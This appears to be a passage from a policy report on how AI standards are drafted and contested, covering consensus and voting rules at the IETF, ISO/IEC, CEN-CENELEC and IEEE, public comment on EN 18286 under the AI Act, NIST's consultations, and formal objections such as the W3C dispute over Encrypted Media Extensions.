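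In September 2025 the chairs issued a last call, the final check for objections before a text leaves the group, but it failed. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that several participants raised fundamental problems. One was that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so a preference about "AI" is like a preference about which programming language a developer may use. Because search engines use AI throughout, a publisher who refused AI might drop out of search results without meaning to. The chairs' slides for a November 2025 meeting, the IETF's *AI Preferences*, add that many new participants had joined since the spring and that nobody had seen how strong the disagreements were. The chairs moved the delivery date to August 2026.

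The last call worked as Resnick says it should, because reasoned objections stopped a text that had seemed nearly finished. It also shows how a chair can mistake agreement among the people present for consensus, since the group's apparent consensus disappeared when others arrived.

Over the following year the group narrowed its aims. In slides for an IETF meeting in Zürich soon after the last call, the chairs wrote that consensus on a training preference seemed possible once the group had sorted out definitions and an exception for search. The category for other uses of AI was much harder. It became "AI output" in the autumn of 2025, was missing from the December draft, and returned as "AI use" in 2026. In March 2026 the chairs said that the group had removed many contentious terms and was trying to finish a minimum viable product, according to the meeting minutes (IETF, 2026).

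In April the group met in Toronto for three days. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record several polls of participants. In one, on whether search excerpts must be "verbatim", 75% wanted to remove the word to allow translation and text-to-speech. Another showed a strong preference for a broad definition of AI training, because some participants feared that a developer could train a model for a harmless purpose and later use it to generate content. The minutes label both results preliminary, pending confirmation on the mailing list.

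The September 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) again limits the training category to generative models, although that narrower idea lost the April poll. It also drops the word "verbatim". A vote in April would have settled both points, but the poll left them open to change.

The same draft warns in capitals that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS" of the group in whole or in part. The August 2026 date has passed without a standard. Messages on the IETF mailing list from early November show the group preparing for a meeting in San Francisco and polling on another in February 2027.

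### Thresholds at ISO and IEC, CEN and CENELEC, and IEEE

Most standards bodies seek consensus while they draft and then hold a vote. The vote ends the process and makes the result less dependent on the chair. All the bodies below require more than a simple majority, so a text with substantial opposition usually fails.

| Body | Who votes | When a text passes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National bodies | At least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
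| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies | At least 55% of the votes are in favour, and they come from countries with at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted |
| IEEE | A balloting group of individuals or companies, formed for each standard | At least 75% of the group return a ballot, fewer than 30% of those abstain, and at least 75% of the yes and no votes are in favour |

None of these bodies counts abstentions towards its approval percentages. The ISO and IEC row follows the Directives that applied until October 2026. The edition that replaced them is the first to give both bodies a single set of procedures (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO's preview of the edition's twenty main changes lists none to these thresholds (ISO, 2026). ISO's May 2026 newsletter states the test more simply, as approval by at least 75% of the members casting a vote (ISO, 2026).

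Suppose SC 42, the worldwide AI committee, holds a vote on a draft about testing hiring software. All 30 participating members vote, 20 in favour and 10 against, and no other country takes part. The draft just meets the two-thirds test, but it fails because a third of the votes are against it and the limit is a quarter.

With 30 votes cast, a draft can pass with seven votes against (23.3%) but not eight (26.7%). Supporters of a draft facing a 20 to 10 split can still get it passed by persuading four opponents to abstain, which makes the count 20 to 6 and lowers the share against to 23.1%. Compromises often aim for such abstentions, since a country that dislikes a text but can accept it may well abstain. The Directives also disregarded any vote against that came without technical reasons, which would have the same effect on the count.

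When only participating members vote, the one-quarter limit makes the two-thirds test redundant. The two-thirds test matters because other national bodies may vote too. If the 30 participating members split 19 to 11 in favour, and 20 countries that took no part in the drafting all vote in favour, only 22% of the 50 votes are against, which is within the limit. But only 63.3% of the participating members support the draft, so it fails. The test stops countries that did none of the work from outvoting the committee, a danger that led to a dispute in the ballot on OOXML, Microsoft's document format.

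The European count gives large countries extra weight. Germany, France, Italy and Spain together could block a standard that the other 30 countries all supported. An outsider therefore has much more reason to persuade some national bodies than others.

IEEE also sorts the members of each balloting group by their interest in the subject, for instance as producers, users or academics, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. This keeps one industry from adopting a standard alone, but not from blocking it. In a group of 90 with 30 producers, the producers could defeat a standard by all voting no, since only 67% would then be in favour. The categories are also based on people's relationship to the product. The users of hiring software are employers, so a group could be balanced without anyone representing applicants.

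IEEE requires the drafting group to respond to anyone who votes no and explains why. The drafting group then sends any unresolved objections to the whole balloting group, whose members can change their votes. Even a single objector can therefore put an argument before every voter, although voters are free to ignore it.

### How the search for consensus changes a text

When drafting, a committee that needs consensus has to deal with objections that a majority could ignore. This helps minorities that can give reasons for their objections. The critics who said that AI is a technique and not a purpose did not need a majority, because the group had to rework its categories once the chairs accepted that the point was serious and unanswered. A minority that merely dislikes a proposal has much less influence, because the others can call its objection a matter of taste.

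Consensus also gives leverage to people who lose little by waiting. At the Toronto meeting, participants argued that AI systems which fetch pages to answer questions are replacing search traffic, and that small publishers are losing visitors as a result. Each month without a standard signal hurts these publishers, while a developer that would rather have no signal loses nothing. The published record does not show that anyone stalled for this reason, and the objections in the last call were substantive. But the incentive exists regardless, and the side that is in a hurry will usually give up more to get an agreement. Some publishers may stop waiting, since outside schemes such as RSL and Content Signals already offer categories for AI input.

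A deadline changes this bargaining but doesn't necessarily make it fairer. Under the rules that ISO brought into force in October 2026, a project must reach approval within 36 months or be cancelled automatically, though an international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. An opponent who wants no standard at all now knows how long it has to hold out. The deadline can hurt someone who wants the standard but with a stronger clause, because the committee will have less patience for the objection as the date approaches. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC responded to delay differently, deciding in 2025 to shorten the procedure itself.

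The third effect is on the wording. Two sides that cannot agree on a rule can often agree on a sentence that each interprets differently, or on leaving the matter out. AIPREF did this with the question of when someone may ignore a publisher's preference. The December 2025 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) named priorities that could justify doing so, including free expression, safety, research and accessibility, and gave examples, such as a person who needs automated captions.

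In Toronto some participants wanted to keep a list like this, because cautious libraries and universities might otherwise assume that the exceptions no longer applied. Others replied that the IETF had no mandate to write exceptions into what looked like a licence, and that parts of the text relied too much on American law. Participants settled on strict neutrality. The list was gone by September, and Keller and Thomson now state that the document does not address "if, how, or when" anyone should follow a preference. This wording lets libraries conclude that their legal exceptions are intact and publishers conclude that the document grants none.

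Neutral wording is sometimes right. The IETF is badly placed to decide copyright law for the whole world, and a signal that everyone can parse is useful even without agreement on its consequences. Neutral wording is more dangerous in a safety standard. If a JTC 21 working group cannot agree on how often a person must review a hiring system's rejections, it may write "at appropriate intervals". Everyone can accept the phrase because it leaves the interval to the provider. Applicants then have no guaranteed frequency of review, and nobody has had to argue against giving them one.

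### When a person without a vote can use consensus

People without a vote gain most from consensus while a working group is still drafting. In JTC 21, working group experts have no vote on adoption, so a specialist from a consumer group and one from a large company have the same formal standing. The group needs a text its members can accept, and an expert who shows that a test misses a whole class of errors gives the others a reason to change the text. Changes are also easier to make at this stage because no national body has committed to a wording yet.

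The advantage shrinks once balloting begins. Under the earlier Directives, sustained opposition did not apply when member bodies voted on a draft, because the voting rules took over. An ETUC objection that a chair would have had to take seriously during drafting does not count as a vote, however good it is. To stop a draft in the imagined SC 42 ballot, an outsider would have to persuade eight national bodies to vote against it. Reasons still have some use, since a country that votes no has to give them, and a well-prepared consumer group can supply them to a sympathetic delegation. They matter less in the European formal vote, which is a simple yes or no.

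The IETF lets newcomers object much later in the process. Newcomers were among the people who stopped the AIPREF draft in September 2025, at the last call, when the text was supposed to be finished. At the same point in CEN or CENELEC, a vote would have been in progress, and they could have taken part only through their national body. But the IETF's openness also causes delays for other people who have no vote. Publishers who hoped for a signal in August 2025 still had none in November 2026, and the next newcomer with a serious objection can delay it again.

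## Public comment and what happens to it

Commenting on a draft is usually the only formal way for people outside a standards committee to change its text. At the IETF, a comment goes to a mailing list that the whole working group can read. A comment on a JTC 21 draft goes through more stages, and at each one someone can reword it, merge it with others or drop it.

### The path of one comment

A lawyer who represents rejected job applicants and wants to change EN 18286, the standard on quality management, must first find the draft. Her national standards body's website should explain how to get it. Anyone in a CEN or CENELEC country may comment during the public enquiry, even without belonging to the national body, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin on the work of JTC 21.

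Some national standards bodies make it easier than others to see a draft. The Greek body's portal displays CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft. DIN sells a later draft from €173.40 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). When the blogger adamleonsmith announced the enquiry in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a reader asked whether people outside the CEN process could see the draft anywhere.

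She also has to check the deadline, because national bodies may close their own consultations before the official enquiry ends. The enquiry on EN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, but the law firm CMS gave 27 December as the closing date.

National bodies take comments through a web portal or a template. The usual template is a table with one row per comment. The commenter names the clause, marks the comment as general, technical or editorial, explains the problem and proposes new wording. The last column is for the committee's answer.

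The contents page of CEN-CENELEC's draft lists clause 9.4 on post-market monitoring, the checks a provider makes on a system that customers already use. Suppose the clause told providers to "collect feedback on performance from relevant sources" (this wording is invented). The lawyer expects providers to ask only employers, who never find out about the good applicants the software rejected. She could make this point in two ways.

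| Column | A complaint | A comment with replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | Whole document | 9.4 |
| Type | General | Technical |
| Comment | The draft ignores the people whom AI systems reject. | Employers never see wrongly rejected applicants again, so their feedback will not reveal these errors. |
| Proposed change | None | After "relevant sources", add "including complaints from affected persons". |

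The complaint may be correct, but an editor can answer it with "noted" and leave the text alone. To do more, the editor would have to work out which clause is at fault, write a fix and persuade the working group to accept it. For the second comment, the group only has to decide on five words. Anyone who opposes them has to explain what is wrong with collecting complaints from "affected persons", a term the draft already defines. If someone worries about the burden on small firms, the group can narrow the wording and still accept most of the comment.

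Someone who thinks a management standard is the wrong tool for protecting applicants can't express that objection as an insertion in clause 9.4. The form suits people who want to repair a draft much better than those who want to replace it, and it suits experienced drafters best.

The comment then goes to the national body, whose mirror committee has to settle a national position. JTC 21's secretariat asked national bodies to ensure comments "reflect national consensus" and are of high quality, according to slides it gave to the Council of the EU in September 2025. This spares the working group many duplicate and confused comments. But if software companies on the mirror committee oppose the lawyer's five words, the national body may never send her comment to the working group.

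She can instead go through a sympathetic liaison or partner organisation, which can send comments of its own. JTC 21 has 17 such organisations, by adamleonsmith's count. ETUC did this at an earlier stage, during the committee's internal ballot on two drafts in June 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes how ETUC's task force met on 13 June, agreed on a single set of comments and sent it to the working group responsible for quality management.

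Once the comments are in, the project editor proposes an answer to each one. Experts who disagree with an answer can file a "reconsideration request", which the working group discusses at a resolution meeting. JTC 21 followed this process for a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. The enquiry on that standard closed in December 2025, and according to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter, the editor published the proposed answers on 13 January. Experts had until 10 February to contest them, and the group was due to meet on 12 February.

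The routine saves time because the group can focus on disputed answers. It also gives the editor's first proposal a large advantage, because someone has to notice a bad answer and challenge it before the deadline. The lawyer would normally need an ally in the working group to do that for her.

The committee records in a table whether it accepted, changed or rejected each proposal, ideally with a reason. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, so unless her national body tells her the outcome, the lawyer may have to buy the finished standard to see whether her five words are in clause 9.4.

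### Being heard, getting a reply and getting a change

The lawyer has a right to be heard. In an annex to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC say the enquiry is open to all interested parties "via the members", meaning through the national bodies.

The lawyer has a much weaker claim to a reasoned reply. EU law on standardisation obliges standards bodies to answer comments from one another and from the Commission, but not from members of the public. CEN states in its report for 2025 that it replied to all the comments the law covers and took due account of them. The lawyer's national body can expect an answer to the comments it submitted, but she will hear that answer only if the body chooses to pass it on.

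No commenter has a right to a change, so a comment's influence depends on what the commenter can do if the committee ignores it. A national body can vote against the draft, and the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard. Late in 2025, Commission officials reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed improvements it would need before it could qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafting team began what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". An applicants' lawyer with the same criticisms would have had neither power and could only have hoped that somebody agreed with her.

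The Commission also comments earlier than the public does. At JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives confirmed that they would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. By the time outsiders see a draft, the working group has therefore already revised it to satisfy the Commission, whose approval it most needs. The committee then takes a risk if it reopens a clause the Commission has just approved, even in response to a good comment.

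### The October 2025 measures

All this takes time, and by autumn 2025 JTC 21 was well behind schedule. On 30 September the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the work of all committees, put new AI projects on hold unless the Commission had requested them. At a meeting on 14–16 October the boards adopted two further measures intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026.

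The first measure let CEN and CENELEC publish a draft without a formal vote if it won enough support at the public enquiry. JTC 21 would then deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, and CEN-CENELEC promised that work on that version would begin immediately after publication.

An accepted comment normally changes the text that the committee is about to publish. Under this measure, the lawyer's five words could at best appear in the second edition. Until then, providers could follow the first edition and, once the Commission had cited it, gain a presumption of conformity. Her comment could still influence her country's vote, but the country could only accept or reject the whole draft.

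In the second measure, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments", so their experts, including those from consumer groups and trade unions, would comment on texts they had previously been writing. People without a vote have most influence while a text is still being drafted, so they had more to lose from this change than the national bodies did.

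MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reports that leaders of several of the AI standards asked CEN and CENELEC to bring back the usual consensus-building. These leaders were objecting from inside the process, and they have as much reason as anyone to want their standards finished. ETUC also reported concerns among working group experts, and said that the chair of JTC 21 had worked with the working group chairs and project leaders to prepare an implementation plan that took those concerns into account.

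CEN and CENELEC defended the package as "exceptional and temporary" and as a balance between speed and inclusiveness. They pointed out that they had consulted the Annex III organisations, working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, and the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The Commission backed them in Copenhagen, where its representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Such a shortage is a reasonable argument for concentrating the available experts in one group.

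The urgency was justified in October 2025, because companies still expected to have to comply from August 2026 without any standards. An imperfect first edition, quickly revised, could well have been better for them than a good standard two years late. It might even have been better for job applicants, if each provider would otherwise have made up its own rules.

The point about the open enquiry is less convincing, because an enquiry can be open to everyone and still have no effect on the text. The first measure ensured this for any draft that passed. A promise to start on the next version doesn't set a date for publishing it, and companies that have built their procedures around the first edition will have a reason to resist changes.

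There is also less reason to hurry now that legislators have postponed the Act's high-risk duties. But the general reform due in early 2027 will make direct publication normal, so the package's omission of the formal vote is less exceptional than CEN and CENELEC suggested. The reform is still better for commenters than the package, because it keeps the formal vote for drafts with agreed technical changes.

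### How EN 18286 failed its first vote

EN 18286 was the first of the drafts requested by the Commission to reach public enquiry under these measures. The project had started in October 2024. The working group agreed unanimously on the text on 14 October 2025, the day the technical boards began their meeting.

The national bodies then rejected the draft. By the end of the enquiry in January 2026, it had received 1,288 comments and failed both parts of the European voting test, because too few countries were in favour and they represented too little of the population. ETUC's newsletter reports this result but not the number of votes on each side.

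Unanimity in the working group was weak evidence of how countries would vote, because the mirror committees that settle national positions may include many people who had never worked on the draft. The October measures may also have added votes against, though this is a guess, since ETUC does not report the countries' motives. A country that broadly supported the draft but wanted important changes would normally vote in favour and attach its comments. In this enquiry, enough votes in favour could have sent the text straight to publication with those comments unanswered, so voting no was the safer way to get changes.

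Whatever the motives, the defeat helped the commenters. The draft could no longer go directly to publication, and the committee had to deal with the comments in the current edition. If the draft had passed, the committee could have left all 1,288 comments for the next edition.

The editor prepared an answer to every comment, and the working group set aside five days in London, from 2 to 6 March, for reconsideration requests. The group had to limit what it discussed, because covering all 1,288 comments in five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each.

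A separate formal vote followed and closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue of iTeh, an online standards shop. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced the approval without giving a tally. It mentioned that ANEC, the consumer organisation, had contributed to the standard from the beginning.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates the adoption to 12 July. The Commission cited the standard in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers that apply the standard are now presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management.

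The catalogue prints both versions of the scope, which show that the committee changed the text between the two votes. The enquiry draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The final scope drops "improvement" and adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service, and that it is not specific to any sector.

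The committee may have added the sentence to align its documents rather than in response to public comment. ETUC's November 2025 newsletter quotes almost the same sentence from the newly approved scope of a different JTC 21 standard, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The standard may also still contain requirements on improvement, even though "improvement" was dropped from its scope.

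The two votes are therefore the strongest evidence that the enquiry mattered. National bodies rejected one version and approved a later one, so the committee had probably met enough of their objections. It is much harder to tell how many of those objections came from people outside the national committees. BSI's *BS EN 18286 Artificial intelligence*, the British page for public comments on the draft, showed 23 comments. Some of the 1,288 comments will have come from members of the public in other countries, but many must have come from national committees and organisations that already followed the work.

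Publishing the table of comments and answers would show what happens to public comments. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are made.

### Where the later drafts stand

The other requested standards are further behind. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed only EN 18286 as published among the main standards for the Act's high-risk duties.

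- Risk management: the working group dealt with more than 400 reconsideration requests before it finished the draft in December 2025. The enquiry version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026.
- Cybersecurity: after the redrafting that the Commission prompted, the draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) forecasts publication on 12 January 2027, just after the target that the October measures set.
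- Logging, transparency and human oversight: these formed a single draft in February 2026 but had become three separate parts by July. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which deals with logging, has gone out for comment.
- Bias and datasets: experts reviewed both drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and hoped to send them to the Commission by 15 June. Both were still under development in July.
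- Conformity assessment: the working group had aimed for an enquiry by February 2026, but this draft too was still under development in July.

The risk management draft will be the most important test of the comment process, because it covers how a provider decides that a risk is acceptable. Its consultation has been confusing for outsiders. The Finnish standards body SFS (2026) took comments from 10 May to 9 July, while DIN took them from 11 September to 11 November, and these dates are hard to reconcile with a single twelve-week enquiry. If enough countries vote in favour, the October measures would allow CEN and CENELEC to publish the draft and leave the comments for the next edition, even though legislators have since given them more time.

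### How NIST handles comments

NIST, the American standards institute, also asks for comments, but nobody votes on the result. The agency writes a draft, publishes it for free, reads the responses and decides what to change. No national body filters the comments, so the lawyer's five words would reach the agency as she wrote them. NIST usually posts the comments online, so anyone can compare them with the final text.

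The AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, went through this process several times. NIST asked for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December, and released two full drafts in 2022 before the final version in January 2023. NIST counted about 400 sets of comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations.

The first draft sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. The second draft replaced these categories with a single list of seven characteristics, such as safety and privacy, and the final version kept that list. This sequence suggests that comments contributed to the change, but it does not show whose comments they were.

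The April 2024 draft of NIST's later companion document on generative AI suggested more than 400 actions for managing risks. After public consultation, the final text of July 2024 had just over 200. The shorter document was easier to use, but commenters had no procedure for demanding an explanation when NIST dropped an action they supported.

The clearest example of comments leading to changes is NIST's draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful AI models, for instance to develop weapons. NIST heard from more than 70 experts after releasing the first draft in July 2024, and in January 2025 it published a second draft with an account of what it had changed in response. NIST gave more attention to developers who release their models openly and to other companies in the supply chain. It also gave more weight to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do without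 it. Commenters could see from the account which arguments had led to changes, although it didn't include a reply to each one.

In 2025 NIST began a pilot project on "zero drafts", in which it collects ideas from anyone who wants to contribute, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The first subjects included testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. Contributors do not need to join a committee or reach consensus, and they can influence the structure of a standard before any voting member has committed to a position. Their influence is less secure afterwards, because the standards body applies its own rules and can rewrite the whole text.

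Outsiders have easier access at NIST than in JTC 21, but less protection against decisions they dislike. The national bodies could stop EN 18286 until the committee had dealt with their objections. Nobody outside NIST can do that there, and the agency answers to the government of the day. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, which had been through a year and a half of public consultation.

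## Formal objections and appeals

A comment is a request for a committee to change its text, and a negative vote counts against the text. A formal objection, which some bodies call an appeal, requires someone in authority to answer it or to delay the disputed decision until they have.

The difference matters most to people whose proposals have already been rejected. Suppose JTC 21 had ignored the lawyer who wanted five more words in EN 18286, and her national body had voted no in protest. The standard would still have passed if enough other countries supported it. Under CEN-CENELEC's 2026 rules, a national body must justify a negative vote, but nobody has to answer the justification, and comments made at the formal vote are held until the next review.

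| Route | Who may use it | Grounds | Who decides | Does work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC appeal | National bodies | Breach of the rules, or harm to trade, safety, health or the environment | The next level up, ending with the governing councils | No |
| CEN-CENELEC appeal | National bodies, partner organisations and some affiliated bodies | Breach of the statutes or internal regulations | For JTC 21, the two technical boards | Rarely, but final approval may have to wait |
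| Opinion on a European draft | ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS | Any concern about the draft | Nobody; the committee considers it and replies | No |
| IETF appeal | Anyone | Neglect of the person's views, or a seriously wrong technical choice | Chairs, area director, steering group, then architecture board | Not automatically |
| W3C formal objection | Anyone | Technical or procedural | A council; until 2023, usually the Director | Drafting continues, but final adoption waits |
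| Article 11 objection | EU member states and the European Parliament | The standard does not fully meet the legal requirements it covers | The European Commission | No |

The ISO and IEC row follows the Directives that applied until October 2026.

### Appeals in ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC

SC 42, the worldwide AI committee, is a subcommittee of the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. A country that disputes an SC 42 decision appeals first to that parent committee, then to the management boards of ISO and IEC, and finally to their governing councils. The current ISO/IEC Directives keep separate procedures for appeals against decisions by a subcommittee, a technical committee and a management board.

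Under the earlier rules, an appeal about a draft had to raise a question of principle or show that the text could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. Liaison organisations had no right of appeal. Appealing was difficult even for national bodies, and all four that appealed against the approval of OOXML in 2008 failed.

The European rules allow a few more parties to appeal. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 1* (2024) gives this right to national members, partner organisations such as ETUC and ANEC, and affiliated standards bodies from neighbouring countries. Partners may appeal only about work they have contributed to. The policy does not mention individual experts, members of the public or liaison organisations such as Equinet, so the lawyer would have to persuade ETUC, ANEC or a national body to take up her case.

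The appellant also has to show that a decision broke the statutes or the internal regulations. If JTC 21 considered the lawyer's comment and rejected it for a poor reason, that is not grounds for appeal. There might be grounds if the committee never considered a comment that her national body had submitted, because the rules require it to evaluate every comment from the enquiry. A successful appeal would only get the comment considered.

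An appellant has three months from the circulation of the decision to appeal, pays its own costs and bears the burden of proof. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC then have three months to rule on an appeal against a decision by a joint committee such as JTC 21. If the two boards agree, their ruling is final. If they disagree, the case goes to the Presidential Committee, which the two organisations share.

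Work continues during an appeal unless the appellant provides evidence of a serious risk to health, safety, the environment, the security of persons or competition rules. Fundamental rights are not on this list, so ETUC could ask for a halt over a standard that let triage software miss seriously ill patients, but would struggle to get one over a standard that let hiring software reject qualified women. This gap is serious because the same committees now write standards for a law on fundamental rights.

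An appeal has more force at the end of the process. After a positive formal vote, the technical board notes the approval of the standard "unless an appeal has been lodged", so even a weak appeal could delay publication. The clause containing this phrase covers the formal vote and does not make clear whether an appeal has the same effect when the committee skips that vote.

### The Opinion of the societal organisations

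Since January 2017, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have also had the right to submit an "Opinion" on a draft during the enquiry or the formal vote. SBS gained the same right in September 2024. The organisation fills in a form stating its view, its part in the work and any comments it has already made. According to CEN-CENELEC, the Opinion is not part of the ballot and cannot affect the result. It is entered in a register that the technical boards receive at each meeting, and the organisation learns what followed from its Opinion.

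The Opinion is therefore the weakest form of formal objection. It obliges the committee to respond but cannot stop anything. According to CEN (2025), committees have committed to considering each Opinion and giving feedback, particularly on unfavourable ones. CEN received 57 Opinions across all fields in 2025, 11% more than the year before. Of these, 38 were favourable, 15 unfavourable and 4 abstentions.

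Two-thirds of the Opinions supported the draft. This probably helps the other third, because a committee can dismiss an organisation that opposes everything more easily than one that usually approves. It would be more useful to know how many of the 15 unfavourable Opinions led to a change, but CEN's report does not include that figure.

The register is also less useful if the organisations are absent when the boards discuss it. ETUC (2024) published their concern that members-only sessions of the technical boards would gain the power to take decisions. These sessions now take decisions, which CEN says it compiles and sends to the four organisations afterwards.

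### Appeals at the IETF

Anyone can appeal at the IETF, on technical as well as procedural grounds. Rules from 1996 let a person argue that a working group failed to consider her views properly, or that its technical choice seriously endangers the quality of the result. Someone who thinks the AIPREF group has defined AI training badly could therefore challenge the definition itself, which she could not do in an appeal against JTC 21.

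She would first have to take the matter to the group's chairs. If they did not resolve it, she could go to the area director who supervises the group, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. The board can annul a steering group decision but cannot replace it with its own. An appeal must come within two months of the decision and set out the facts in detail.

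Appeals go first to the people who made the decision, which lets them correct an honest mistake quickly. But an objector has to argue her case several times before she reaches anyone who had no part in the decision.

### Encrypted Media Extensions at W3C

The best-known formal objection in web standards concerned Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which lets browsers play copy-protected video without a plug-in. The browser passes the encrypted video to a separate module that decodes it. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) reports that the American film studios' association wanted the standard and that Netflix strongly backed it.

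The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, was a voting member of W3C. But under the rules at the time, W3C's Director, the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, decided what to do about objections. EFF filed a formal objection after W3C took on EME in 2013. When it became clear that the largest companies and W3C's leadership were committed to EME, EFF offered to drop its opposition in return for a safeguard.

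The safeguard concerned laws against circumventing copy protection, such as section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. These laws can apply even to someone who infringes no copyright. Suppose a researcher gets past the protection on a decoding module and finds a flaw that lets a malicious website take over the computer. A company could threaten to sue her for the circumvention alone. Under EFF's proposal, W3C members would have promised to use these laws only in combination with another legal claim. They could still have sued a pirate for copyright infringement, but not the researcher for circumvention alone.

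The proposal would also have protected archivists, people who adapt videos for viewers with disabilities, and new companies that build compatible products. It asked members to give up a legal power, which is unusual for a technical standard. But W3C already had an intellectual property policy that bound its members, and EFF wanted to extend that policy.

W3C's leadership rejected the compromise and offered a discussion group that had no binding powers and was not due to report until long after W3C had finished EME. EFF also objected when the working group's charter came up for renewal. W3C explained that its process required an attempt to resolve the objection, and that the process was not confidential but members' discussions were. It then renewed the charter.

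In July 2017 the Director overruled all the members' objections. Doctorow (2017), EFF's representative at W3C, reported that the consortium announced on 6 July that it would publish EME without safeguards for accessibility, security research or competition. The Director argued that EME improved on older ways of protecting video. MacSurfer's *EFF resigns from W3C in wake of EME DRM standardisation* quotes Berners-Lee as saying that encrypted content "is safer in the browser" than in a downloaded app. EFF replied that the promised gains in privacy and accessibility depended on people being free to inspect and adapt the software.

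EFF's reply was strong because it addressed the Director's own reasons. A browser may well be safer than a plug-in, but users cannot be sure if researchers risk a lawsuit for checking.

The overruling led to the first appeal against a Director's decision in W3C's history, which put the matter to a vote of the members. Besides EFF, another member, the Ethereum Foundation, also objected formally, and it made its objection public in August. Pitts (2017) explained in *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation* that many of the foundation's developers did security research or built software with web technology.

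W3C members backed EME by 58.4% to 30.8%, with the rest abstaining, according to a Register report quoted in ePanorama's *World Wide Web Consortium abandons consensus, standardizes DRM with 58.4% support* (2017). Excluding abstentions, 65.5% were in favour and 34.5% against. The same split would have failed at IEEE, ISO or IEC. W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

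The appeal delayed EME by about ten weeks and did not change the text. It did reveal that a third of the members who took a side opposed the standard. But the vote was secret, so outsiders could not see which companies had supported it. EFF, which was on the losing side, said that many members' representatives had privately called EME a terrible idea, but the secrecy makes this impossible to check.

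W3C's Director no longer makes such decisions. Under the process W3C adopted in 2023, staff first try to settle a formal objection. If they fail, a council decides. The council consists of the chief executive and the members of two standing boards, and the member organisations elect most of those board members. The council can exclude people with a conflict of interest, and it must explain its decision in a report at least as public as the decision in dispute.

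A council might well have approved EME too, since most voting members wanted it. But it would have had to explain in writing why researchers did not need protection, and no single person could have overruled everyone. The objection would still have gone to insiders, because every council member comes from W3C's leadership.

### Article 11 objections to harmonised standards

In Europe, an appeal to CEN and CENELEC can only challenge how the committee reached its decision. A claim that a harmonised standard demands too little has to be made under Article 11 of the European Union's (2012) regulation on standardisation. Under that article, a member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover.

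The European Commission told the Ombudsman that if a formal objection comes after a standard's reference has appeared in the Official Journal, the Commission can keep the reference, keep it with a restriction or withdraw it. Article 11 also allows an objection before publication, in which case the Commission decides whether to publish the reference. An early objection is better for the people affected, because no company has yet built its procedures around the standard.

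A restriction can remove the legal benefit of a single clause. Suppose a cited standard had a clause on bias that required providers of hiring software to test for discrimination by sex but not by age. A government could argue that this falls short of the AI Act. If the Commission agreed, it could keep the reference to the standard but declare that the clause gives no presumption of conformity. Providers could still use the rest of the standard, but they would have to prove in some other way that they had dealt with bias.

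The Commission did something similar in 2015, when it cited a standard for earth-moving machinery after a formal objection but excluded the clause on how well the driver can see (Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27). Article 11 therefore lets the Commission correct the content of a standard after the committee has finished with it, which CEN and CENELEC's own routes do not allow.

The weakness of Article 11 is that the Commission decides whether an objection succeeds. If the standard has already been cited, the Commission's own officials have assessed and approved the text. The Commission must consult experts from the member states, but a single country cannot dictate the decision. The rejected job applicant cannot use Article 11 herself, though she can ask her government or a member of the European Parliament to pursue an objection.

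### What an objection can achieve without a veto

In all these routes, someone other than the objector makes the final decision. An objection can still be useful if overruling it is more trouble than accepting part of it.

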